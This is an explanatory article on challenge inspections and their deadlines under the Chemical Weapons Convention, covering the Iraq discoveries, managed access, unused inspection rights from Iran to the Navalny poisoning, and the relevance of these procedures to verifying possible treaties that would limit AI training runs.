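# Challenge inspections and short-notice verification timelines in arms control

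## What a short-notice inspection is for and what its deadlines measure

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit by international inspectors to a site where one state suspects another of breaking an arms control treaty. The suspecting state names the site, and the suspected state has already agreed to such visits by joining the treaty. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the production, possession and use of chemical weapons since 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, contains a similar procedure called on-site inspection (OSI). Both procedures follow a sequence of deadlines, some only hours long. Researchers considering possible treaties on AI have begun to study arms control for precedents.

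Whether an inspection deadline is short depends on how long it would take to remove or hide the evidence. Three days is too little time to clear out a factory but more than enough to move a truckload of barrels.

### Why treaties have inspections

In April 1984 US Vice President George Bush presented a draft ban on chemical weapons in Geneva to the Conference on Disarmament, the forty-nation body that was negotiating one. He argued that a treaty is a contract, and that no sensible government signs a contract unless it can find out whether it is getting what it was promised. According to the Conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he said each member would need to know that the others had destroyed all the stocks and production plants they declared, and that they had no undeclared ones.

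Inspectors can check destruction by watching it at the sites a state lists, but visiting those sites cannot show that the list is complete. Bush called checking for completeness the most formidable part of the problem, because many states could make chemical weapons in secret and hide them fairly easily, and because a weapons plant looks much like a plant for ordinary chemicals. He told the delegates that the essence of verification was "deterrence of violations through the risk of detection", and did not promise that inspectors would catch every violation.

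Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a low risk of being caught encourages other states to cheat too. Each has less to fear from cheating, and a reason to cheat pre-emptively in case its rivals have already started.

Viktor Issraelyan, the Soviet delegate, answered Bush the same morning. Most of his reply was Cold War polemic, but one point still holds up. He argued that there is no universal system of control and that each method of verification has to fit the specific activity a treaty prohibits or permits. A procedure that works for nerve gas may therefore be useless for something else, however fast it is.

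### Routine visits and challenges

A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly timed visit to a declared site, and it implies no accusation. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), which is close to the final text, requires a state to declare the precise location and a detailed inventory of any chemical weapons, and every production facility it has owned since 1 January 1946. Inspectors then visit those places to check that the declaration is accurate. Meselson, in *Implementing A Global Chemical Weapons Convention*, called this the easier part of the problem.

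A challenge inspection starts from a specific suspicion. The US General Accounting Office's *Arms Control* (1991) described it as a response to suspected weapons work at facilities that a state had not declared. The right that states finally agreed on, in *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, is broader. It lets a member demand an inspection of "any facility or location" under another member's control, including a declared plant.

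Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described challenge inspections as a "safety net" beneath the routine system and reported that the treaty's framers expected each kind of inspection to strengthen the other. Presumably, routine inspections make it harder to cheat at a declared plant and so push a violator toward a secret one, which a challenge inspection can reach. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned Congress that the treaty's routine inspections were not designed to detect undeclared activity, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).

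### "Anywhere, anytime", and the retreat from it

Hansard's *Chemical Weapons* records Malcolm Rifkind, a British Foreign Office minister, telling Parliament that he had tabled a proposal on challenge inspection in Geneva on 14 February 1984. Bush's draft followed two months later. It included what he called an "open invitation", under which each member would open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities to international inspection at short notice.

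This was a startling offer at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union had never carried out even a routine on-site inspection of each other, Smithson notes in *Still Rudderless*, and they checked their existing agreements with satellites and other intelligence, known as national technical means. Smithson sums up the American draft as inspection at any time and any place with no right of refusal. Colonel James Covington, who ran the chemical weapons negotiations branch of the US Joint Staff in the early 1990s, objected that the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal" had become attached to the proposal and went well beyond what Washington intended. He has a point about place, since Bush's pledge covered government facilities and did not mention purely private ones. Moscow disliked the draft, and Issraelyan called it a setback in July 1984, according to NZPA-Reuter's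 *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*.

The Soviet position then changed, which tested the Americans' own willingness to receive inspectors. This happened in separate talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Washington proposed inspections at "any time and place" in March 1987 and was surprised when the Soviets accepted. By August US negotiators had presented a much smaller plan. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* said the earlier version could have let Soviet inspectors spy on Western facilities unrelated to the treaty. A State Department spokeswoman denied any softening. She argued that the two sides had meanwhile agreed to scrap all the missiles instead of keeping a hundred warheads each, and that a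 total ban is easier to police. Her argument is correct but incomplete. The new plan did keep surprise visits to suspect sites, but the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was openly worried about espionage that same week.

The chemical talks shifted in the same way four years later. According to a British minister in Hansard (1991), the United States proposed a new text on challenge inspections on 15 July 1991, with Britain, Japan and Australia as co-sponsors. It barred inspectors from some sites and limited their access at others. Washington feared that other countries would use a chemical treaty to look at stealth aircraft, according to Deseret News' *U.S. eases treaty demand for open and immediate chemical arms inspections*, which relayed a New York Times report.

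Covington said that the challenged state and the inspectors would first negotiate the perimeter, the agreed boundary of the site. Inside it they would follow "managed access", which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the treaty if it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concern. France and Germany wanted something more intrusive, but China and the non-aligned states rather liked the American plan, which surprised Covington.

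Article IX of the finished treaty grants an inspection "anywhere without delay", and a few lines later it grants the inspected state the right to protect sensitive installations. The US executive branch later told the Senate committee that the result largely reflected the American proposal. Managed access slows an inspection because each negotiation over a boundary or a locked room takes hours, which the host can also use to clean up the site. American intelligence analysts warned the same committee that a state could exploit those delays to thwart a challenge at an undeclared site.

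### What Iraq had hidden

While the diplomats were narrowing the right of access, inspectors in Iraq were discovering what routine visits had missed. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material is not used for weapons, visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, those facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne belonged to the team the agency set up in April 1991, when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open its weapons programmes to inspection after its defeat in the Gulf War.

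The first mission found bombed buildings that someone had stripped of equipment and, in places, wrecked further. Reconnaissance photographs taken right after the inspectors left showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside the fence. The second mission went to look for these discs, which were magnets for enriching uranium, or concentrating the isotope that bombs need.

The next two inspections were a rough experiment in how much speed matters. The inspectors traced the equipment to a military camp, but the Iraqis refused them entry. After protests at the highest level, they got in three days later and found no trace of it. Three days after that, they located the equipment again and went to another camp unannounced. Guards again refused them entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues chased it by car. They photographed nearly a hundred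 heavy vehicles, some with the equipment only half covered. Within days, Iraq handed over a list of its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

On 15 May 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that widens its rights to information and access. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* presents it as a response to Iraq. According to the IAEA, the protocol aims to let inspectors conclude both that a state has diverted no declared material and that it has no undeclared material. Iraq did some of its hidden work at Tuwaitha, a declared site, as well as at the several secret sites that people often focus on when they retell the case. In PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, a set of conversations among specialists in nuclear inspection, one specialist stresses undeclared activities at declared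 locations, "at places that the Agency knew about".

### From suspicion to verdict

Eight stages separate a violation from a verdict on it. The table sets them against the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Stage | What happens | Fixed time in the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Intelligence, a defector or a news report points to a breach | No |
| Decision to accuse | A government decides whether to request an inspection | No |
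| Authorisation | The Executive Council, an elected body of member states, can stop the request | Yes |
| Notice | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see | Yes, as a guaranteed minimum |
| Access | Inspectors travel from the point of entry (the airport or port where they land) and negotiate their way in | Yes |
| Inspection | Inspectors work on the site | Yes, unless both sides extend it |
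| Report | Inspectors write up what they found | Yes |
| Judgement | Member states decide whether a breach occurred | No |

Some stages overlap. Under Article IX, the Executive Council's deliberations may not delay the inspection, so the team prepares in the meantime. For authorisation, the chemical treaty has a red-light rule, under which the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, while the test ban has a green-light rule, under which it goes ahead only if the council votes to approve it. Unlike the other times in the table, the notice period protects the inspected state by setting the minimum warning inspectors must give.

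The blank at the top of the table matters more than any number below it, because it means a government can wait a week or ten years to act on a suspicion without missing a deadline. Article IX encourages states to ask each other for clarification before they request a challenge inspection, and it limits how long the other state may take to answer, but that period also starts only when a state asks. The test ban treaty likewise sets no deadline for requesting an inspection. At the end of the process, the Executive Council must review the final report "as soon as it is presented", but it has no deadline for reaching a conclusion.

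Tucker's 2002 workshop walked 28 experts through an imaginary challenge inspection. Perhaps by accident, it illustrates the asymmetry between the untimed decision to request an inspection and the timed response. In the scenario, the United States suspects a chemical complex in an invented country. A doctor back from humanitarian work has repeated what a plant worker told her, an intercepted phone call mentions missing ingredients, and infrared images show odd activity at night. The scenario includes no dates for this evidence, and no record of how long the National Security Council took over its recommendation or the president over his decision. Exact times begin when a messenger delivers the request at 7:45 a.m. on Monday, 1 July. A summons to the Executive Council follows at 8:30 and a meeting at 1 p.m.

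### When an inspection is fast enough

An inspection is fast enough to detect a violation if the evidence is still there when inspectors arrive, but it is fast enough to prevent the harm only if they arrive before the prohibited act is complete. An inspection can easily meet one condition and not the other.

The relevant delay is the whole stretch from the start of the violation to the moment inspectors get inside:

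delay = suspicion + decision + authorisation + notice + access

An inspection can prevent a violation only if this sum is smaller than the time the prohibited act takes. Suppose a banned activity lasts 90 days and a rival government needs 100 days to notice it and decide what to do. Cutting the remaining stages from a week to an hour would not help, because the activity would already be over. If the government needs only 85 days, the same cut reduces the total from 92 days to just over 85, which is before the activity ends.

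Some evidence of a violation fades by itself, starting from the act. Other evidence disappears because someone removes it, usually starting when the violator expects inspectors. That may be at formal notice, or much earlier if newspapers have already reported the accusation. At the first Iraqi camp, three days were enough to remove everything, while at the second the lorries were still moving when inspectors arrived.

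How much this depends on surprise is disputed. Lieutenant Colonel Karen Jansen, who led UN inspection teams in Iraq, acknowledged that no-notice visits had helped but did not think they were essential. In a passage that the Senate committee reprinted, she wrote that Iraq had months to clean up the obvious sites, yet trained inspectors could still tell when something was wrong, and that getting access was what mattered. US intelligence analysts concluded from the same inspections that even teams with far greater powers than the chemical treaty allows might not find what a determined state wants to hide.

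Both views seem right, but about different evidence. The Iraqis could bury their magnets but not destroy them, because the metal was too thick even for modern explosives. At another site, Tarmiya, the huge electrical supply revealed a plant whose contents were gone. A stock of nerve agent, however, can be hidden in little more than a shed, and the committee considered 100 tons or less enough for a war between neighbours.

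Whether an inspection can prevent harm depends on the kind of violation. Keeping a forbidden stockpile is an ongoing violation, so an inspection that finds one can still stop its use. A nuclear explosion is over before anyone can suspect it, so an inspection can only establish the facts afterwards and discourage future explosions through the prospect of exposure. For cases between these extremes, the Senate committee urged that international action not depend on incontrovertible proof, since many people could die before anyone obtained it.

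### The training run as a prohibited act

The same test applies to AI if a treaty forbids certain training runs. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Thousands of specialised chips in a data center adjust the parameters a little at a time as they process an enormous body of examples. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Hardware can be measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or roughly 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day at full speed. The length of a run is its total FLOP divided by the number of chips and by the speed each chip actually achieves, which is always below the rated speed, so a developer with more chips can finish the same run sooner. Baker imagines an agreement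 under which an independent auditor would have to approve in advance any run above some threshold of computation. A state could break such a rule inside a building that does lawful work for the rest of the year. When the run ends, the chips go on to the next job, leaving a file of parameters that anyone with access can copy elsewhere, along with whatever logs the operator chose to keep.

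## The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, contains the right to request a challenge inspection and the vote that can stop one. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, one of the texts in *Schedules of Chemicals* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sets most of the deadlines. The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the convention, and its Director-General sends out inspectors from its staff, the Technical Secretariat. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure has been used only in exercises like the one Tucker's experts worked through in 2002.

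### The request

A government sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. It must specify the accused state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and its proposed observer. It must also describe the suspected breach, cite the relevant treaty provisions, and give the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General has one hour to acknowledge receipt.

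The accusing government can leave the site's location out of its request and withhold it until the Director-General needs it to notify the accused state, 12 hours before the team lands. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, which sets out the American government's reading of the treaty, this is meant to reduce the chance that the accused state learns early which site the inspectors want to see. The same analysis holds that a government need not reveal sensitive intelligence to support its request. Tucker's experts noted that the treaty sets no standard of evidence and requires only a "concern". They also recognized that inspectors with vague information do not know where to look. They expected the accusing government to tell the team more than it told the council, where secrets tend to leak.

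In the experts' imaginary case, the form naming the site is timed at 3:45 a.m. on 2 July, twenty hours after the request, and the accused state receives its notice at 4:00. The delay keeps the address secret but not the accusation, because the request names the accused country and goes to all forty-one governments on the council. If that country is a member, it knows at once, and if not, the experts thought it would soon hear from a member. A state with only one secret plant could then guess which site the inspectors would visit.

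### The council's twelve hours

The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes.

The accusing and accused states may not vote, but the threshold stays at 31. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and nine of them can prevent the motion from passing by voting against it, abstaining or being absent. The Western group holds ten seats, one of which always goes to the United States under an agreement within the group. If the United States requested the inspection and the accused state was also on the council, the other nine Western members could do this by staying away. If the accused state was not on the council, they would need one more member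 to stay away with them.

This red-light rule, the reverse of the test ban's, was a compromise. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the council to decide whether to allow each inspection, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. The second group got most of what it wanted. If the council fails to meet within its 12 hours, the inspection goes ahead. Tucker's experts pointed out that many of the council's diplomats worked in Brussels, not The Hague, and might not receive instructions from their capitals in time.

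### Notice and travel

The Director-General must give the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, including the location of the site, the flight details and the inspectors' names. The state must confirm receipt within an hour. By then it can no longer object to anyone on the team, though the treaty already excludes nationals of the accused or the requesting state. Each member has designated points of entry in advance so that inspectors can reach any site in the country from at least one of them within 12 hours.

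In practice the pace probably depends on airlines. If the OPCW uses an aircraft it owns or charters, the treaty requires it to file a flight plan six hours before the plane leaves the last airfield outside the country, and the host must approve the plan at least three hours before departure. But as of 2002 the organisation had no aircraft and had found both buying and chartering too expensive. A charter would also need visas for the crew and clearance from every country on the route. In Tucker's scenario, thirty inspectors therefore take commercial flights with six tonnes of equipment, split across four flights because most seats are already sold. Four inspectors land 33 hours after the request, and the last ten arrive about a day later.

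In the scenario, the host counts its deadlines from when those first four people land, so sending a few people ahead is an easy way to start the countdown.

### From the airport to the fence

At the point of entry, the team hands the host its mandate, which turns the request into working instructions. The host may check the inspectors' equipment. Tucker's experts estimated that a host who insisted on examining every item could take four to six hours, but the treaty does not let the host postpone any deadline because of these checks.

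Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording every land, air and water vehicle that leaves the area named in the request. It can keep logs, take photographs or film the gates, or it can let some of the inspectors go ahead and do this themselves. According to the American analysis, the duty is meant to record, and perhaps discourage, attempts to move evidence out before the team reaches the area. It starts rather late for that, because the host has by then known the location for at least 24 hours without having to record what left. For up to another day, the accused state's own record may be the only one.

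By hour 24 the host must either accept the perimeter in the request or propose another. The accusing state must draw its line at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. Otherwise, according to the American analysis, a state could force its way into a building by drawing the perimeter along the walls. The host's alternative must enclose the whole requested area and should stay close to the requested line. It should meet at least two of three tests: it does not cover a much larger area, it runs a short and even distance from the requested line, or it leaves part of that line in view. Because the closeness provisions use "should", the United States concluded that a host may draw the line wherever it likes as long as the requested area is inside. A larger perimeter gives the inspectors more gates to watch and keeps them farther from the requested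 area.

By hour 36 the host must have brought the team to the perimeter, even if the two sides still disagree on where it should run. For a remote site the journey may begin as early as hour 12. The inspectors can now watch the exits themselves, from a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside. They may photograph and film departing traffic, take samples of air, soil and waste water, and point instruments inward. They may also inspect outgoing vehicles, within limits negotiated with the host. American negotiators insisted on the phrase "vehicular traffic" so that inspectors would have no right to search every vehicle. Private cars and people on foot are exempt, so someone can walk out with a hard disk or a small flask in a coat pocket.

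If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter, they can keep negotiating at the site for up to 72 hours. After that the host's version becomes final, so the host can get the perimeter it wants by waiting. The delay hurts the inspectors far more than the host, whose main risk is that the final report must assess how well it cooperated.

The host must let the team inside the requested perimeter "as soon as possible", and by hour 108 at the latest. Tucker's scenario shows how easily a host can use the deadline to avoid granting access sooner. The imaginary government agrees on a perimeter at hour 28, brings the team to the site by hour 33 and finishes its safety briefing at hour 36. Its officials then tell the inspectors that, under the convention, access begins at hour 108, and keep them outside for three more days. This is surely a misreading of the treaty, but the inspectors cannot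 enforce a better one.

Once inside, the team has at most 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. The hours run day and night, but briefings before and after the work do not count. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and use more intrusive ones only as necessary, which is awkward with so little time. In the scenario, the host sends all the workers home, supposedly to help, and the team loses time at several buildings because nobody can find the keys.

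### Two timetables

The table gives the latest time for each step, in hours after notice, if the accused state gets the minimum 12 hours' warning.

| Step | Undeclared site | Declared site |
|---|---|---|
| Team lands at the point of entry | 12 | 12 |
| Host starts recording departing vehicles | 24 | 24 |
| Host accepts the perimeter or proposes another | 36 | Declared boundary normally applies |
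| Team reaches the perimeter | 48 | 36 |
| Team enters | 120 | 39 |
| Team leaves | 204 | 123 |

For an undeclared site, the timeline adds up to 204 hours, or eight and a half days, with 12 hours' notice, up to 108 hours between the team's arrival in the country and its access to the site, and up to 84 hours of inspection. If the notice arrives at 6 a.m. on a Monday, the team lands at 6 p.m. and spends Tuesday negotiating the perimeter. It reaches the site at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, waits outside until 6 a.m. on Saturday, and has to leave by 6 p.m. the following Tuesday. The total could be longer, because 12 hours is the minimum notice and the host can agree to extend the inspection.

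At a declared site, the boundary already on file normally serves as the perimeter. The host must bring the team there within 24 hours of its arrival, and briefing and planning may take another three hours. With the same Monday notice, the inspectors are inside by 9 p.m. on Tuesday and finished by 9 a.m. on Saturday. The team at the undeclared site would have entered at 6 a.m. that Saturday.

According to the analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the negotiators wanted a challenge inspection of a declared site to be at least as fast as a routine inspection there. Routine inspectors get access between 39 and 123 hours after notice, depending on the type of site. Access is fastest at former weapons factories and slowest at plants handling chemicals such as phosgene, which industry uses in bulk. Declared laboratories for weapons development have a separate limit of 36 hours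 after the inspectors arrive, because routine inspectors do not visit them and no one has agreed in advance which rooms are open to inspection.

The fast timetable applies to the declared plant. The slow one applies to the rest of the factory grounds, to every undeclared site, and to the general chemical works that the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities", even though their owners have declared them. Undeclared sites get more warning because they may be air bases or private laboratories with real secrets and no connection to chemical weapons. As a result, the treaty gives the longest warning at the places where a violator would be most likely to hide something.

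### The report

The inspectors must give the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office, and it then goes to both governments and the council. The accused state must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and it may ask the Secretariat to withhold confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons.

The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection, according to both the OPCW's text and the Federation of American Scientists' copy, *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's copy, *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, is missing some words from the provision, so its 30 days run from "the further distribution and consideration" of the report, which would put the deadline after the report had already been distributed.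 On the slow timetable, the final report could arrive more than 38 days after the notice.

The council then considers whether a breach occurred, whether the request was within the treaty's scope and whether the accusing state abused its right. The United States reads the treaty as letting the council "address" concerns but leaving each government to decide for itself whether a state has violated it. The negotiators left this point ambiguous because some developing countries wanted an international verdict. If the council finds abuse, it can consider making the accusing state pay some of the costs. At the end of Tucker's scenario, the inspectors have found unresolved oddities but no banned chemicals, and the accused government demands that the accuser pay its expenses, its lost profits and punitive damages.

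### What the host may cover

Within the perimeter, managed access makes almost everything negotiable. On a routine inspection, the team has general rights to interview staff, read records, and take photographs and samples. In a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, according to the American analysis, the team has to negotiate the host's agreement to each of these activities.

Part X lists some measures that a host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can remove sensitive papers from offices and shroud displays, stores and equipment. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. It can also restrict the analysis of a sample to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. This protects a company's recipes, but inspectors could miss a new agent that is not on the lists, even though the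 convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon.

Two of the measures allow the host to shroud "computer or electronic systems" and to log computers off and switch off devices that display data. This probably hinders inspectors little in a chemical plant, since a nerve agent leaves traces in the pipes and drains. But if the computers themselves were under suspicion, the same measures would let the host hide the evidence.

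Random selective access limits how many places the team may see. The host sets a number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a sensitive building, and the inspectors choose which ones. In Tucker's scenario the host allows five rooms out of fifteen in a research laboratory. If one room holds the evidence and the inspectors choose blindly, they have a one in three chance of opening it. With evidence in two rooms, the chance of finding at least one is

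1 − (13 choose 5) / (15 choose 5) = 1 − 1287/3003 ≈ 57%

where "13 choose 5" is the number of ways to pick five rooms from the thirteen innocent ones. These odds would deter some violators, though perhaps not a determined one.

Inspectors with good information should do much better, because Part X refers to buildings "of their choice". The host in the scenario quietly replaces this choice with a random draw of room numbers, and the five rooms drawn are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a hallway and asks to see it, but the officials refuse because its number was not drawn. The next day they refuse to let the team sample drums of what looks like chemical waste and offer waste water from the treatment plant instead.

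That offer is an attempt to meet the host's duty under managed access. A host that withholds anything must make "every reasonable effort" to show in some other way that what it withholds is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. According to the American analysis, the host must try but need not succeed. The treaty also leaves "sensitive installation" undefined, so a host can interpret the term broadly, and it need not explain why it is invoking national security. Hosts may not use these protections to conceal a violation, but an inspector in front of a covered machine cannot tell whether a host is doing so.

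Experience from exercises is more encouraging. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop about trial inspections at British government facilities, held mainly to learn how to protect secrets. One lesson was that a host that prepares carefully can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Another was that inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful. These trials show that an honest state with secrets can usually satisfy inspectors. They are weaker evidence about a dishonest state, because the hosts had no chemical weapons to hide.

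The observer from the accusing state is another source of friction. The host may refuse the observer, in which case the final report must record the refusal, or accept the observer and decide how much of the site to open to him. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room throughout the inspection, so he called a press conference and accused them of a cover-up.

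### Private sites and American law

A government can order its army to let inspectors in, but it may need a court's permission to enter a private factory. Part X therefore requires states to allow "the greatest degree of access" compatible with their constitutional rules on property and searches. The United States wanted this wording because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures.

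The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that would host and escort the inspectors, sets out the rules for private American sites in *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. The rules cover any private facility, including those that have never had to declare anything. After the OPCW notifies Washington, American officials choose when to give the owner and the operator written notice, which must include any appropriate evidence that the accusing state has supplied. The notice also says whether a government team is available to help the site prepare, at no charge.

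The facility has four hours to consent. If it does not, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. Four hours is a small part of the 108, but whether and when a warrant will be issued is harder to predict. BIS's rules set no time limit for obtaining one, and an American judge will ordinarily want probable cause to believe that a search would find evidence of a crime. The treaty requires much less than that, and it lets the accusing state withhold its best intelligence. A request that satisfies the Director-General could presumably fail in an American court.

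The American government holds that it would not violate the treaty if the Fourth Amendment limited what inspectors could see. It accepts in its analysis that constitutional constraints "may, in some cases, delay or restrict access". Every member can invoke the clause, including those whose courts are not independent of the government.

### Asking first

Article IX also contains a slower, less confrontational procedure. A government with doubts about another member can ask it for an explanation, and the other must answer within 10 days. The two can also arrange an inspection between themselves. Under American rules, a company that receives an official request for information in such a case has five working days to reply to BIS, which leaves the U.S. government a little time to write its own answer.

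A government can also send its question through the Executive Council. The council forwards it within 24 hours, the accused state has 10 days to respond, and the council passes on the answer within another 24 hours, so the process can take up to 12 days. If the government finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for a second round, in which the Director-General may set up a group of experts to examine the available information. The treaty sets no deadline for this group. After that, the government can ask for a special session of the council.

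If the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the council, the government can seek a special session of the Conference, the meeting of all member states. A third of the members must support the request, and the session normally has to convene within 30 days. The process could take three months from the first question to the opening of the session. A government that thinks the matter is urgent can seek a session without waiting 60 days. A state under suspicion can also use the council to clear its name.

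A state may demand an inspection without consulting the other state first, but Tucker's experts thought that many governments would take this as an insult. They recommended private talks for minor matters and an immediate challenge for serious ones, such as the production of chemical weapons, because a question alerts the violator. A state with something to hide can use the 10 days it has to answer to move the evidence, and even the slowest challenge inspection takes less time than that.

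## Accusations that led to no inspection request, from Iran to Ukraine

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. The OPCW Director-General confirmed this to the Executive Council in July 2025 in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). He added that no state had requested an "investigation of alleged use", the treaty's separate procedure for reports of a chemical attack. The exiled Russian news outlet Meduza also described the inspection mechanism as never used in its early 2026 explainer, *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. In the disputes still running in November 2026, governments were sending notes, questions and invitations.

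The inspectors still practise. In May 2025, thirteen of them rehearsed with live chemical agents in Slovakia. But that month 51 of the 193 member states had still not designated their points of entry, so a team sent to one of them would first have to find out where it was allowed to land. The Secretariat was also still asking governments for help with aircraft, 23 years after Tucker's experts noticed that it had none.

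According to the Director-General, the treaty's drafters designed these procedures for a different political environment, and members have instead asked for ad hoc missions in places including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine.

### Iran, Cuba and Myanmar

By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Iran had denied it. Tucker cites an unclassified CIA report to Congress for the accusation and notes that Washington never requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors could have gone to any site in Iran that the United States named, but naming one would have revealed something about what American intelligence knew.

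Cuba's accusation, also unresolved in 2002, concerned a specific site, the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Because the base is under American control, though on Cuban soil, Cuba could have requested a challenge inspection there, but it did not. Cuba, the United States and Iran all sat on the Executive Council at the time.

In January 2002 John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve doubts about compliance. He called them a "flexible and indispensable tool" and rejected the view of some members that requesting one was an abuse of political power. Some officials and analysts already worried that the procedure would lose all credibility if nobody used it soon.

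A later American accusation also led to no inspection request. At the members' annual conference in November 2019, the United States alleged that Myanmar had once had a chemical weapons programme and never declared it. Myanmar replied that it had never had any such ambition and was willing to address concerns constructively, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a set of daily reports from the meeting. An undeclared past programme is close to what the negotiators had in mind when they wrote the challenge procedure, since a former weapons plant is fixed in place and hard to clean completely.

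Governments settled many lesser problems by milder means. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) lists informal clarifications, technical help from the Secretariat, and council decisions that set specific targets for a lagging state. Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks these methods worked well until chemical attacks in Syria and the English city of Salisbury split the membership. His evidence is mostly about states that had fallen short in carrying out the treaty, which is a different problem from a state deliberately hiding something.

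### Salisbury and the technical assistance visit

In Salisbury in March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility. Several laboratories identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed.

Britain invited the OPCW to carry out a technical assistance visit. Article VIII of the convention lets a member ask the Secretariat for expert help, and the Secretariat can send a team to that member's territory. The team collects samples from the victims or the scene and passes them to laboratories that the OPCW has tested and approved, some for environmental samples and others for blood and tissue. The laboratories report which chemicals they found.

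Such a visit can identify the poison but cannot establish where it was made, because the team enters by invitation and a government can only invite it into its own country. The Secretariat confirmed that the poison in Salisbury was a Novichok but, as Meduza points out, did not formally find Russia in violation of the treaty.

Britain could have requested a challenge inspection of a laboratory in Russia, but it would have had to name the laboratory, and the chemical evidence pointed only to a country's old weapons programme. A host may also limit sample analysis to chemicals on the treaty's lists, which did not include the Salisbury poison in 2018. Russia could therefore have let inspectors take samples in the right place and still lawfully prevented them from testing for the poison.

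The members later added the agent used in Salisbury to the list of chemicals under the strictest controls. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals, and Russia proposed adding five. Both proposals covered the agent. The council adopted the three countries' proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February. Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, after Russia had revised its version. The additions took effect 180 days after the formal notification, more than two years after the attack.

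Western governments also used sanctions. The European Union (2022) reported that it had sanctioned ten Russian nationals and one entity over the Salisbury attack or the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

### Navalny's poisoning in 2020

Navalny fell ill on a flight inside Russia on 20 August 2020. He survived and reached the Charité hospital in Berlin. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok in his samples. The OPCW also worked in Germany at the government's request. Its analysis identified a cholinesterase inhibitor from the Novichok group, according to a later joint statement published by Germany. Cholinesterase inhibitors block the enzyme nerves need to switch off a signal. An investigation by the news organisations The Insider and Bellingcat later implicated officers of the FSB, Russia's security service.

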